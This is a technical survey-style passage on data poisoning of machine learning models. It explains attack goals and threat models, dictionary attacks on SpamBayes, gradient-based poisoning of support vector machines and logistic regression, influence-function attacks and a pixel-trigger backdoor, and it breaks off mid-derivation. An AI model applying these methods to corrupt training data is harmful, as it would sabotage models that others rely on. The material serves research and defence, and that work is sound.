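# Data poisoning of learning algorithms: back-gradient optimisation and attacks on feature selection and biometric templates

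## What poisoning is and what the attacker is assumed to control

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine learning system through its training data. An attacker adds or alters training examples, called poisoned points, so that the trained model makes mistakes that suit the attacker. Poisoning is studied in adversarial machine learning, a field that draws on both computer security and machine learning. Security researchers took an early interest because spam filters, malware detectors and intrusion detectors are repeatedly retrained on material that attackers write. Later work studied attacks on image classifiers, feature selection (the methods that decide which measurements a model keeps), and biometric systems that update their stored record of a user's face over time.

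Poisoning changes the model itself, so everyone who relies on it afterwards uses the changed version. Evasion, the other main attack on a model's predictions, happens after training and disguises a single input, such as a malware file, without changing the model.

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, mentions a few cases from outside the laboratory. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations and picked up offensive statements from users. A group of extremists submitted wrongly labelled pictures to corrupt Google's image search results. Neither case required any mathematics, because both systems trained on whatever the public sent in.

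### Learning from labelled examples

In supervised learning, a training algorithm works from examples. Each example has features, which are the numbers that describe it, and a label, which is the right answer. A spam filter's features might record which words occur in an email, and the label is "spam" or "legitimate". For images of handwritten digits, the features are the brightness values of the pixels, and the label is a digit from 0 to 9. Training picks a function that predicts labels from features. When the possible labels form a fixed list, that function is a classifier, and the surface in feature space where it switches from one label to another is its decision boundary. The boundary is a line or a curve if there are two features, and a number if there is only one.

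Picking the function requires a score. The loss measures how far a prediction lies from the true label. Minimising the loss alone tends to produce functions that fit accidents of the training set, so most methods add regularisation, a penalty on complicated functions. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, write the criterion for a linear model as

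$$\min_{w,b}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big) + \lambda\,\Omega(w), \qquad f(x) = w^\top x + b.$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $x_i$ holds the features of example $i$, and $y_i$ is its label. The vector $w$ contains one weight per feature, $b$ is a constant offset, and $f(x_i)$ is the prediction. The loss is $\ell$, the penalty is $\Omega$ (for example, half the sum of the squared weights), and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the loss.

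Developers usually fit a model on training data, choose settings such as $\lambda$ on separate validation data, and keep test data for a final estimate of the model's error rate. This procedure relies on the assumption that future inputs will resemble the training examples, and a poisoner deliberately violates it. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) calls this assumption stationarity.

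### One point and a moved boundary

A classifier with a single feature might put its boundary midway between the means of a lower class and an upper class. Each class has ten training points, and the means are −1 and +1, so the boundary is at 0. An attacker then adds one point at 10, labelled lower class. The eleven lower-class points now sum to −10 + 10 = 0, so the class mean rises from −1 to 0 and the boundary moves to 0.5. Every upper-class input between 0 and 0.5 now gets the wrong label.

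More generally, one point at $x_c$, added to a class of $n$ points with mean $m$, moves the boundary by

$$\frac{x_c - m}{2(n+1)}.$$

The shift grows in proportion to the distance of the poisoned point, so any limit on the damage has to come from outside the classifier. If the system accepts no value above 3, the attacker's best choice is 3, and the boundary moves only to 4/22, or about 0.18. The values a poisoned point can take are its feasible set, and for many attacks the size of that set matters as much as the number of points. More honest data also weakens the attack. With 1,000 points in the lower class, the same point at 10 shifts the boundary by about 0.005.

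The number of errors depends on how many inputs lie near the boundary. If both classes are equally common and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, moving the boundary from 0 to 0.5 roughly doubles the error on the upper class, from 16% to 31%, and reduces the error on the lower class from 16% to 7%. Overall error rises only from 16% to 19%, so someone who watches only average accuracy would see a fairly small change.

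### Routes into the training set, and who assigns the labels

Some systems learn from data that users supply, and an attacker can be one of those users. PDFRate, an online tool that checks PDF files for malware, lets users confirm or dispute its verdict. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, point out that a malicious user could gradually degrade the tool by repeatedly sending wrong feedback. Collaborative spam filters are similarly exposed because they retrain on emails that users have labelled. Xiao and colleagues note that anyone with an account protected by the filter can manipulate the emails in their own inbox, which are part of the training data.

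Malware researchers also collect samples from online services such as VirusTotal and from honeypots, which are machines that deliberately expose known vulnerabilities so that malware will infect them. An attacker can easily leave a file where a honeypot will catch it. Choosing the file's label is harder, since anti-virus software usually assigns it. The attacker then has to build a file that does the intended damage in training and gets the intended label from the anti-virus software.

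The attacker typically controls the features of a poisoned point but can influence its label only indirectly, if at all. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the term clean-label poisoning for attacks in which somebody else does the labelling, and considers this a realistic assumption for supervised learning. Much of the experimental literature assumes an attacker with more control. Muñoz-González and colleagues write that attackers do not typically control labels, yet in their algorithm the attacker chooses a label at the start and it stays fixed. That assumption fits PDFRate's feedback form well, but it fits a honeypot only if the attacker can also fool the anti-virus software.

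### Goal, knowledge and capability

Barreno and colleagues proposed the first widely used classification of these attacks in 2006, with a network intrusion detector as their running example. They sorted attacks along three axes. An attack is causative if it influences training and exploratory if it only probes or analyses the finished system; these are now usually called poisoning and evasion. It violates integrity if it lets intrusions through as normal traffic, and availability if it causes so many errors of all kinds that the system becomes useless. It is targeted if it concerns a particular input or a small set of inputs, and indiscriminate if nearly any error will do. Later authors reorganised the scheme around the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, and most papers now state their assumptions in those terms.

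*Goal.* Integrity and availability carry over from 2006, along with the choice between targeted and indiscriminate attacks. Muñoz-González and colleagues added a distinction that matters only when there are more than two classes. An error-generic attack seeks any misclassification; an error-specific attack seeks particular wrong labels, such as 8s that the model reads as 3s. With two classes there is only one wrong answer, so the difference disappears. (Some authors use "targeted" to mean error-specific, which causes a good deal of confusion.)

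Backdoor attacks are integrity attacks that can cause many errors without visibly degrading service. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) stamped a white square of 3 by 3 pixels onto between 5% and 20% of their training images and relabelled those images as class 0. Their three classifiers then assigned at least 96.67% of stamped test images from other classes to class 0. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, accuracy on unstamped images changed by at most 1.15 percentage points. A backdoor also requires the attacker to tamper with inputs at test time, because the square must be present to trigger the error.

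An attacker with perfect knowledge knows the training data, the feature set, the learning algorithm, the objective it minimises, and the trained parameters. Few real attackers know this much, but researchers study the case because it gives an upper bound on the damage. An attacker with limited knowledge uses a surrogate for whatever is missing. They can replace unknown training data with similar data from similar sources. If they don't know the learning algorithm, they can train a different one, compute poisoned points against it, and hope that those points also harm the real system. NIST calls these levels of knowledge white-box, gray-box and black-box.

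The attacker's *capability* covers how many points they can inject, what values the points' features may take, and who decides the points' labels. Experiments usually state the number of injected points as a percentage of the training set, which can be misleading, as the best-known early attack shows.

### Early results, 1993 to 2008

Theorists reached the problem before security researchers did. In 1993 Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied a model that Leslie Valiant had introduced. Each time the learner requests an example, an adversary gets to replace it, with probability $\beta$, by anything at all. The adversary knows the true rule, the distribution of the data and the internal state of the learner. Kearns and Li proved that if the learner's error is to stay below $\varepsilon$, then

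$$\beta < \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

must hold for almost any family of rules, whatever the algorithm and however much data or computing time it has. For 90% accuracy, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, and the adversary must control less than about 9% of the examples.

The proof constructs two situations that no learner can tell apart. Suppose one candidate rule makes an input $u$ positive and an input $w$ negative, and another does the reverse. Under the first rule, honest positive examples contain $u$ with probability $\varepsilon$, and the adversary sends $w$ mislabelled as positive at every opportunity. The learner then sees $u$ at rate $(1-\beta)\varepsilon$ and $w$ at rate $\beta$. Under the second rule, $u$ and $w$ swap roles. When $\beta = (1-\beta)\varepsilon$, which gives $\beta = \varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, the positive examples look the same in both situations. The same argument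 works for the negative examples. The learner can therefore only guess which rule is correct, and a wrong guess gives an error of $\varepsilon$.

This is a worst case over data distributions, so it does not imply that a given spam filter breaks down at 9%. Malicious errors are harder to tolerate than random ones. If the errors are random wrong labels on otherwise ordinary examples, learners for some families of rules can tolerate error rates approaching one half. In Kearns and Li's basic model, the adversary can replace only examples selected at random. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares this model with a stronger one in which the adversary also chooses which examples to corrupt. It reports very different results depending on whether the learner must handle every data distribution or a single fixed one.

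Barreno and colleagues modelled an attack that unfolds over time. Their detector accepts as normal any point within a fixed radius of the mean of its past data, and it retrains only on points it has accepted. This rule works like the cap in the one-dimensional example, except that the cap moves with the mean. An attacker who keeps placing points at the edge of the accepted region can drag the detector any distance, but the number of points needed grows exponentially with that distance. If the detector starts with $N$ points, moving it by $D$ radii takes at least $N(e^{D}-1)$ attack points. With 100 initial points, moving it one radius takes at least 172 attack points, and moving it two radii takes at least 639. Barreno and colleagues assumed that all the new data comes from the attacker, and honest traffic in between would raise these numbers. Biometric systems that update a stored face template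 with accepted samples are open to the same kind of drift.

NIST dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. Two years later, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a free spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They assumed that the attacker could write the body of an email but not its headers, and that the victim always trained on the attack emails as spam. Those labels were correct, so all the harm came from the words in the emails.

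SpamBayes scores each word by how often it occurs in spam compared with legitimate mail. Before smoothing, the score is

$$P_S(w) = \frac{r_S(w)}{r_S(w) + r_H(w)},$$

where $r_S(w)$ is the share of spam emails in the training set that contain the word $w$, and $r_H(w)$ is the same share among the legitimate emails. Imagine a training set of 5,000 emails of each kind and a word that occurs in 50 legitimate emails and 10 spam emails. Its score is 0.17, so it is good evidence that an email is legitimate. After 101 attack emails that all contain the word, the score is 0.69. Most words are rare, and a hundred emails are enough to swamp their counts.

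In the dictionary attack, every attack email contains all the words in a long list. When the list was 90,000 common words from Usenet newsgroups, adding 101 such emails to 10,000 others (about 1% of the training set) made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. An English dictionary of 98,568 words did less harm because it lacked slang and common misspellings. Nelson and colleagues acknowledged that at 2% of the messages, the attack emails held more than six times as many words as all the original mail, so the attacker controlled most of the training data by word count.

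The focused attack by Nelson and colleagues targeted a single email that the attacker expected, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. Its success depended on what the attacker knew. With 300 attack emails against a mailbox of 5,000, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the target email changed its classification in 60% of cases. With 100 attack emails and half the words guessed, the classification changed in 32% of cases. These percentages are rough because the study used only 20 target emails.

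### The attack as a bilevel problem

SpamBayes is unusually easy to attack well. Adding a word to an attack email does not change the scores of other words, and it never lowers the expected spam score of the next legitimate email. Nelson and colleagues therefore showed that the best attack email contains every word the victim might receive. In most learners, the features interact, and the effect of a poisoned point depends on the rest of the training set. The attacker then has to search for good points and can judge each candidate only by how training on it would change the model.

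This gives an optimisation with another optimisation inside it, a bilevel problem. Muñoz-González and colleagues state it for error-generic attacks as

$$\mathcal{D}_c^\star \in \arg\max_{\mathcal{D}_c' \in \Phi(\mathcal{D}_c)} L(\hat{\mathcal{D}}_{\mathrm{val}}, \hat{w}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{w} \in \arg\min_{w'} \mathcal{L}(\hat{\mathcal{D}}_{\mathrm{tr}} \cup \mathcal{D}_c',\, w').$$

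The symbols have the following meanings.

- $\mathcal{D}_c$ is the set of attack points that the attacker starts from, $\mathcal{D}_c'$ is a modified version of it, and $\mathcal{D}_c^\star$ is the most damaging version.
- $\Phi(\mathcal{D}_c)$ is the feasible set, which contains every modification the attacker is able to make.
- $\hat{\mathcal{D}}_{\mathrm{tr}}$ and $\hat{\mathcal{D}}_{\mathrm{val}}$ are the attacker's own training and validation data, with no example in common. The hat marks a possible surrogate; under perfect knowledge $\hat{\mathcal{D}}_{\mathrm{tr}}$ is the real training set.
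- $\mathcal{L}$ is the objective that the learner minimises, normally a loss plus regularisation. The symbol $\cup$ joins the clean training data and the poisoned points into one set.
- $w'$ stands for any candidate setting of the model's parameters, and $\hat{w}$ for the setting that training arrives at.
- $L$ is the loss of the trained model on the validation data, which contain no poisoned points. The attacker wants it as large as possible.
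- $\arg\max$ and $\arg\min$ denote the choices that make the expression after them largest and smallest.

In the one-dimensional example, the inner problem is easy to solve because training only requires computing two means, and a short formula gives the boundary for any poisoned point. Most models have no such formula. The poisoned points affect $L$ only through $\hat{w}$, so testing a new value requires retraining. Blind search quickly takes too much computation, so attackers instead follow the attack gradient, the derivative of their objective with respect to a poisoned point's features.

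To make the attack error-specific, the attacker relabels the validation data with the answers they want the model to give, and then minimises the loss on those labels. Inputs that the model should still handle normally keep their true labels, so the same formula also covers integrity attacks. With or without this change, the attacker tunes the poisoning points on $\hat{\mathcal{D}}_{\mathrm{val}}$, so the error there is a biased measure of the damage, and Muñoz-González and colleagues report results on separate test data.

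The attack that needs the least computation is the random label flip, which involves no optimisation. The attacker copies real examples, gives them wrong labels and adds them to the training set. In the one-dimensional example, a typical upper-class point at +1 with the lower-class label moves the boundary by 2/22, about 0.09, less than a fifth of the shift caused by the point at 10. Papers on optimised attacks use random flips as a baseline to test whether the optimisation makes an attack more effective.

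Khan and Abusaqer studied a close variant, in which they changed the labels of existing training images without adding any. They trained logistic regression, a linear support vector machine (SVM) and a random forest on 8,000 MNIST images and tested them on 2,000. The first two separate classes with flat boundaries, while the random forest takes a vote among 100 decision trees.

| Wrong labels | Logistic regression | Linear SVM | Random forest |
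|---|---|---|---|
| none | 90.05% | 84.00% | 94.75% |
| 5% | 87.65% | 81.25% | 94.20% |
| 10% | 85.90% | 80.45% | 94.40% |
| 20% | 83.00% | 79.05% | 94.00% |

Logistic regression lost about seven points of accuracy when a fifth of the labels were wrong. The random forest lost less than one point, and its small changes in accuracy probably mean little, because half a point is only ten test images and the experiment used a single random seed. NIST also warns that label flipping may need a large share of the training set to do serious harm. Choosing the labels carefully makes the attack more effective. Cinà and colleagues cite work showing that random flips can do far less damage than the best choice of flips, and that finding the best choice is NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known.

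## Computing a poisoned point from the learner's optimality conditions

If training ends at a minimum of the learner's objective, an attacker can compute the attack gradient, which measures how the validation loss changes with each feature of the poisoned point, from one trained model. The optimality conditions at that minimum relate the trained parameters to the poisoned point, and differentiating them shows how the parameters change when the point moves. The attacker could also estimate the gradient by changing one feature slightly, retraining the model, recording the change in validation loss, and repeating this for every other feature. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so a single step would then take 784 retrainings.

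### Deriving the attack gradient

Take one poisoned point with features $x_c$ and a fixed label $y_c$. The attacker wants to raise the validation loss $L$, which depends on the point through the trained parameters $\hat{w}$. Writing $\mathcal{A}(x_c)$ for the loss that results from a given $x_c$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_{x_c}\mathcal{A} = \nabla_{x_c}L + \left(\frac{\partial \hat{w}}{\partial x_c}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_w L.$$

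The term $\nabla_{x_c}L$ is the direct effect of the point on the validation loss when the parameters are held fixed. It is zero for logistic regression but matters for models that use stored training examples to make predictions, as some support vector machines do. The gradient $\nabla_w L$ is easy to compute. The matrix $\partial\hat{w}/\partial x_c$, which contains the change in each parameter per unit change in each feature, is hard to compute.

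To find this matrix, the attacker can use the fact that at an unconstrained minimum of a smooth objective, the training gradient is zero:

$$\nabla_w \mathcal{L}\big(\hat{\mathcal{D}}_{\mathrm{tr}} \cup \{(x_c, y_c)\},\, \hat{w}\big) = 0.$$

This is the learner's optimality condition. If the attacker moves the point and the learner retrains, the gradient is zero again at a new $\hat{w}$. The left-hand side therefore stays at zero for every $x_c$, so its derivative with respect to $x_c$ is zero too. Since $x_c$ enters the expression twice, once as a training example and once through $\hat{w}$, the derivative has two parts:

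$$\nabla_{x_c}\nabla_w\mathcal{L} + \left(\frac{\partial \hat{w}}{\partial x_c}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_w^2\mathcal{L} = 0.$$

The matrix $\nabla_w^2\mathcal{L}$ is the Hessian. It holds the second derivatives of the learner's objective and describes how sharply the objective curves in each direction. The mixed term $\nabla_{x_c}\nabla_w\mathcal{L}$ describes how a small move of the point changes the training gradient at the old parameters. Solving this linear system for the unknown matrix and substituting the result into the chain rule gives the formula that Muñoz-González and colleagues identify as the basis of the attacks before theirs:

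$$\nabla_{x_c}\mathcal{A} = \nabla_{x_c}L - (\nabla_{x_c}\nabla_w\mathcal{L})\,(\nabla_w^2\mathcal{L})^{-1}\,\nabla_w L.$$

This technique is called implicit differentiation. The implicit function theorem justifies it if the training gradient is continuously differentiable near the solution and the Hessian is invertible there. If the objective is convex, a zero gradient also guarantees a global minimum. Adding a penalty on the squared weights to a convex loss makes the Hessian invertible, because the penalty adds a positive constant to every diagonal entry.

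### A least-squares example

Suppose a learner fits the line $y = wx$ to the points (1, 1) and (2, 2) by least squares. The clean fit is $w = 1$, which is perfect. An attacker adds a third point $(x, -2)$ and can choose $x$. The attacker measures success on a validation point at (1, 1). With a factor of one half in front of each squared error, the two objectives are

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12(w-1)^2 + \tfrac12(2w-2)^2 + \tfrac12(wx+2)^2, \qquad L = \tfrac12(w-1)^2.$$

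The optimality condition is

$$w(5+x^2) - 5 + 2x = 0.$$

At $x = 1$, the optimality condition gives $w = 0.5$. The Hessian is the derivative of the condition's left-hand side with respect to $w$, which is $5 + x^2 = 6$. The mixed derivative is the derivative of the same expression with respect to $x$, which is $2wx + 2 = 3$. Hence $dw/dx = -3/6 = -0.5$. The derivative of the validation loss with respect to $w$ is $w - 1 = -0.5$, so the attack gradient is $(-0.5)\times(-0.5) = 0.25$. Because this gradient is positive, the attacker should move the point to the right to increase the validation loss.

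A step of size 1 along the gradient takes the point to $x = 1.25$. The derivative predicts a new slope of 0.375, and retraining gives 0.381. The validation loss rises from 0.125 to 0.192.

This learner is simple enough to have an explicit solution, $w = (5-2x)/(5+x^2)$, which shows where further steps lead.

| Position of the poisoned point | Fitted slope $w$ | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.000 |
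| 1 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 3 | −0.07 | 0.574 |
| 5.85 | −0.17 | 0.685 |
| 10 | −0.14 | 0.653 |
| 100 | −0.02 | 0.520 |

The damage peaks near $x = 5.85$ and then declines. A distant point dominates the fit because its influence on the slope grows with $x^2$, but the line through that point has slope $-2/x$, so it flattens as $x$ grows. An attacker who followed the gradient would therefore do better than one who chose the most extreme value, which was always the best choice against the earlier class-mean classifier.

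### Moving the point, and then several points

The full attack repeats one update:

$$x_c \leftarrow \Pi_\Phi\big(x_c + \eta\,\nabla_{x_c}\mathcal{A}\big).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\Phi$ is a projection, which returns the nearest point in the feasible set. For pixels that must lie between 0 and 1, this means clipping each value to that range. After every update, the attacker retrains the surrogate model and computes a new gradient, stopping when the validation loss no longer rises appreciably. In the least-squares example, the ascent ends at 3, the upper limit, when the feasible set runs from 0 to 3, and at 5.85 when it runs from 0 to 10.

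Class labels such as "spam" and "legitimate" are discrete, so the label has no gradient to follow and stays fixed during the ascent. An attacker who controls the label can run the ascent once for each possible label and keep the best result. If someone else assigns the label, the feasible set must exclude every point that would receive a label other than $y_c$, so Muñoz-González and colleagues let the set depend on $y_c$.

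With several poisoned points, the usual method optimises one at a time, holding the others fixed, and makes several passes over the set. One pass is not enough in the least-squares example. With the first point at 5.85, the best place for a second point labelled −2 is about 3.75, and placing it there lowers the slope from −0.17 to −0.27. The first point is then too far out, and moving it to 3.29 lowers the slope to −0.30. Further passes bring both points to about 3.27, where the slope is −0.31.

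### The attack on support vector machines

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, applied implicit differentiation to a learner whose objective has kinks. A support vector machine looks for a boundary with a wide margin on either side. With labels $y = \pm 1$ and a decision function $f$, its hinge loss is $\max(0,\, 1 - y f(x))$, so an example costs nothing once it lies on the correct side and outside the margin. The trained function has the form

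$$f(x) = \sum_j \alpha_j y_j K(x_j, x) + b, \qquad 0 \le \alpha_j \le C,$$

where the kernel $K$ measures the similarity of two inputs (in a linear machine it is their dot product), $\alpha_j$ is the weight of training example $j$, and $C$ is a constant that the developer sets.

The optimality conditions divide the training examples into three sets. Reserve points lie beyond the margin and have $\alpha = 0$, so removing them would not change the trained classifier. Margin support vectors lie exactly on the margin, where $y f(x) = 1$, and have $0 < \alpha < C$. Error support vectors lie inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary, and have $\alpha = C$.

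While every example stays in its set, the solution changes smoothly as the poisoned point moves. The margin support vectors must stay on the margin, and the sum of all $y_j\alpha_j$ must stay at zero. Differentiating these equalities with respect to one feature $u$ of the poisoned point gives

$$\begin{bmatrix} 0 & y_S^\top \\ y_S & Q_{SS} \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} \partial b/\partial u \\ \partial \alpha_S/\partial u \end{bmatrix} = -\,\alpha_c \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ \partial Q_{Sc}/\partial u \end{bmatrix},$$

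where $S$ denotes the margin support vectors, $c$ the poisoned point, and $Q_{ij} = y_i y_j K(x_i, x_j)$. The system has one equation per margin support vector plus one more, so it can be far smaller than the training set.

The attack can fail because of the factor $\alpha_c$ on the right. If the poisoned point moves far enough into the region of its own label, it becomes a reserve point, $\alpha_c$ drops to zero, and the gradient vanishes. Biggio and colleagues therefore copied an example of the opposite class and flipped its label, so that the point started deep in the region of the other label. A long step can also move examples from one set to another, and then the equations no longer apply. The largest safe step is hard to calculate, so they took many tiny steps of constant length and updated the solution after each one with an incremental training algorithm. *Security Evaluation of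 Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) still used a small constant step for the same reason.

They first tested the method on artificial two-feature data, where they could train a machine for every position of the poisoned point and draw the whole error surface. With a linear kernel, the damage grew without limit and the ascent reached a corner of the box they had imposed. With a Gaussian kernel, the ascent stopped inside the box, at a position that also happened to give the highest classification error in the box. Because the gradient depends on the poisoned point only through the kernel, the method produces an actual input even when the kernel is non-linear. Earlier attacks on kernel methods had produced points in an abstract feature space, where an attacker cannot place data.

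The digit experiments used linear machines to separate 7 from 1, 9 from 8, and 4 from 0. Each machine was trained on 100 images, and the attacker had 500 more for validation. In the runs shown, one poisoned image raised the classification error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The attack started from a randomly chosen image with its label flipped, which alone caused a much smaller increase, so most of the damage came from the optimisation. The optimisation also made the images look like blends of the two digits, straightening the foot of the mislabelled 7 until it resembled a 1 and rounding the lower part of the 9 towards an 8.

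These were individual runs with very small training sets. When Biggio and colleagues averaged over many random samples and added more points one after another, the error grew steadily with the number of points but varied widely between runs. They also noted that the ascent returns only feature values, so an attacker must still build a real object that has them. This is trivial for digits, where the features are the pixels, but it can be hard for an email or a program, and they left that problem open.

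### From one learner to all smooth convex learners

*Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) extended the derivation to any learner with a convex, sufficiently regular objective, including learners with constrained parameters. Constraints add unknowns, called multipliers, to the optimality conditions. The attacker differentiates all the conditions together, solves for the derivatives of the parameters and multipliers at once, and keeps only the derivatives of the parameters.

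Their attacker also has a different aim. Instead of raising the error in general, the attacker picks a target model and looks for the smallest change to the data that will produce it:

$$\min_{\mathcal{D}}\; R_A(\hat{w}_{\mathcal{D}}) + E_A(\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{D}_0).$$

The attacker risk $R_A$ measures how far the trained model is from the target, and the effort $E_A$ measures how far the altered data $\mathcal{D}$ are from the original data $\mathcal{D}_0$. In one experiment, the data covered 1,600 wines with 11 measurements each, and the target was a support vector machine that rated wines almost entirely by alcohol content. The optimised attack reached the target with an effort of 370, while a simpler method that moved each example separately needed 515. In another experiment, Mei and Zhu made a logistic-regression spam filter ignore the word "credit". The optimised changes took an effort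 of 232, compared with 390 for deleting the word from every email. In both cases the attacker could edit the features of every training example, far more access than the honeypot or spam-filter attacker has.

A third experiment shows how much the measure of effort shapes the attack. A least-squares line fitted to the number of days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000 has a slope of about −0.1 days per year. The attacker wants to hide this warming trend by changing the records until the slope is zero. If effort is the sum of squared changes, the best attack tilts the entire record around 1950. It subtracts about five days from 1900, adds about five to 2000, and changes the years in between in proportion to their distance from 1950. If effort is the sum of absolute changes, the best attack alters a single year at one end of the record by about 170 days, which would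 be obvious to anyone who plotted the data.

### Influence functions

Statisticians had worked out much of the same calculus in the 1970s and 1980s, for a different purpose. They wanted to know which observations a fitted model depended on most. An influence function answers this by giving one training example slightly more weight and differentiating the fitted parameters with respect to that weight. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the method to modern classifiers. For an example $z$ with loss $\ell(z, w)$, an extra weight $\epsilon$ changes the parameters at the rate

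$$\frac{d\hat{w}}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_w \ell(z, \hat{w}),$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the average training loss. Setting $\epsilon = -1/n$ approximates the effect of deleting the example. Shifting weight from an example to a slightly altered copy gives the effect of moving its features, and the result is equivalent to the attack gradient of 2012.

The formula also shows that an attacker has more influence through examples that the model fits badly, because their loss gradients are large. The inverse Hessian amplifies gradients in directions where the training data vary little, because the other examples barely constrain the parameters there.

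Koh and Liang used this approach in an integrity attack that left every label correct. They froze all but the top layer of Inception v3, a large image-recognition network, and trained that layer on 1,800 images to tell dogs from fish. The classifier labelled 591 of 600 test images correctly. For each of these 591, they searched for changes to training images that would make the retrained classifier mislabel that test image. The changes had to be small enough that each altered training image was identical to the original when stored with the usual 8 bits per colour value.

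For 335 of the 591 test images (57%), altering one training image was enough to flip the prediction. Altering two was enough for 77%, and altering ten was enough for all but one. In a variant of the attack, one altered image flipped the predictions for 16 out of 30 photographs of the first author's dog. That image showed both a dog and a fish, and the classifier had been less confident about it than about any other training image.

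The pixels hardly changed, but the inputs to the top layer moved about as far as a typical training image lies from the centre of its class, so a defender who inspects those inputs might notice the attack. The experiment trained only the top layer, so the attack was in effect on a logistic regression with fixed features rather than on a deep network. This is the convex case that the theory covers. Koh and Liang expected the attack to become harder with more training data.

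### The cost of the linear system

For a model with $p$ parameters, the Hessian has $p^2$ entries, and inverting it takes on the order of $p^3$ operations. A logistic regression for the ten MNIST digits has 7,840 parameters, so its Hessian has about 61 million entries, which an ordinary computer can store. The Hessian of a network with a million parameters would have a trillion entries.

Two standard techniques avoid the matrix altogether. The attack gradient needs only the product of the inverse Hessian and the vector $\nabla_w L$, so the attacker can solve

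$$(\nabla_w^2\mathcal{L})\,v = \nabla_w L$$

for the single vector $v$ and then compute $\nabla_{x_c}L - (\nabla_{x_c}\nabla_w\mathcal{L})\,v$. The conjugate gradient method solves such a system by successive approximation, and all it requires is a way to multiply the Hessian by a given vector. An exact solution takes $p$ rounds, but far fewer often give a good approximation. The multiplication itself needs no Hessian either, because for a small number $h$

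$$(\nabla_w^2\mathcal{L})\,z \approx \frac{\nabla_w\mathcal{L}(\hat{w} + hz) - \nabla_w\mathcal{L}(\hat{w})}{h}.$$

Two ordinary training gradients are enough, and the same trick handles the mixed term.

Each round of conjugate gradients still goes through the entire training set. Koh and Liang found it faster to estimate $v$ from randomly chosen examples, one per step. On MNIST, ten repetitions of 5,000 steps gave accurate estimates with 50,000 draws in total, fewer than the 55,000 training images.

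Both techniques still require nearly exact training. The derivation assumes that the training gradient is zero, which is not true if the learner stops early. If training in the least-squares example stopped at $w = 0.6$ instead of 0.5, the formula would give an attack gradient of 0.21 instead of 0.25. Muñoz-González and colleagues concluded that the approach is impractical for neural networks, because training them to the necessary precision for every step of the attack would take too long. Their alternative, back-gradient optimisation, differentiates through the training steps.

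The formula can tolerate some error, however. Koh and Liang trained a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters for 500,000 steps, but it had not converged and its Hessian was not positive definite. They added a small constant to the Hessian's diagonal and used influence functions to predict how deleting individual training images would change the loss on a test image. The predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the changes measured by retraining. That is accurate enough for ranking training examples, though the network was tiny and the test involved deleting images, not moving them over many steps.

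Kinks in the objective are a separate problem because second derivatives do not exist there. For a linear support vector machine, Koh and Liang got poor predictions from the raw hinge loss and a correlation of 0.95 after replacing it with a smooth approximation. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (Solla and Royset, 2026) presents a more general remedy for convex learners that may have kinks or several equally good solutions. The method smooths the kinks, adds a small squared penalty to make the solution unique, and gradually reduces both changes as the attack proceeds. One test poisoned the elastic net, a linear regression that penalises both the absolute and the squared size of its weights. The attacker could alter the target values of 100 training examples by about 3% of their overall magnitude. The attack raised the average validation error from 8.5 to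 about 17, whereas the best of 2,000 random alterations raised it to 11.3.

### Local optima and upper limits on the damage

Solla and Royset prove that, under suitable conditions, their method converges to stationary points, where no small change improves the attack to first order. Gradient ascent in general has no stronger guarantee. In the least-squares example, an attacker can get stuck in several places. From any start to the right of 0, the ascent reaches the peak at 5.85. From $x = -1$ it stops at −0.85, where the validation loss is only 0.015. From a start to the left of −2 it keeps moving left, and the loss approaches 0.5 without ever reaching it. Attackers can try several starting points and keep the best result, but this doesn't show how much better the best possible attack would be. A defender needs to know this, because a weak attack may only mean that the search was poor.

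Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, calculate upper limits on the damage poisoning can do. Their attacker adds a fixed number of points, with fixed labels and features between 0 and 1, to maximise the loss on the clean training data. They replace the learner's problem with its optimality condition, which turns the bilevel problem into an ordinary constrained one. This step is exact because logistic regression with a squared penalty has only one minimum. The constrained problem is still difficult because the condition contains sigmoid functions, $\sigma(\theta) = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, and products of unknowns, which make the problem non-convex.

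The sigmoids disappear with the help of an inequality. The logistic loss of an example is $\phi(\theta) = \log(1+e^\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the model's score for the example, with its sign chosen so that larger values mean a worse prediction. For any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

$$\phi(\theta) + \alpha\log\alpha + (1-\alpha)\log(1-\alpha) - \alpha\theta \;\ge\; 0,$$

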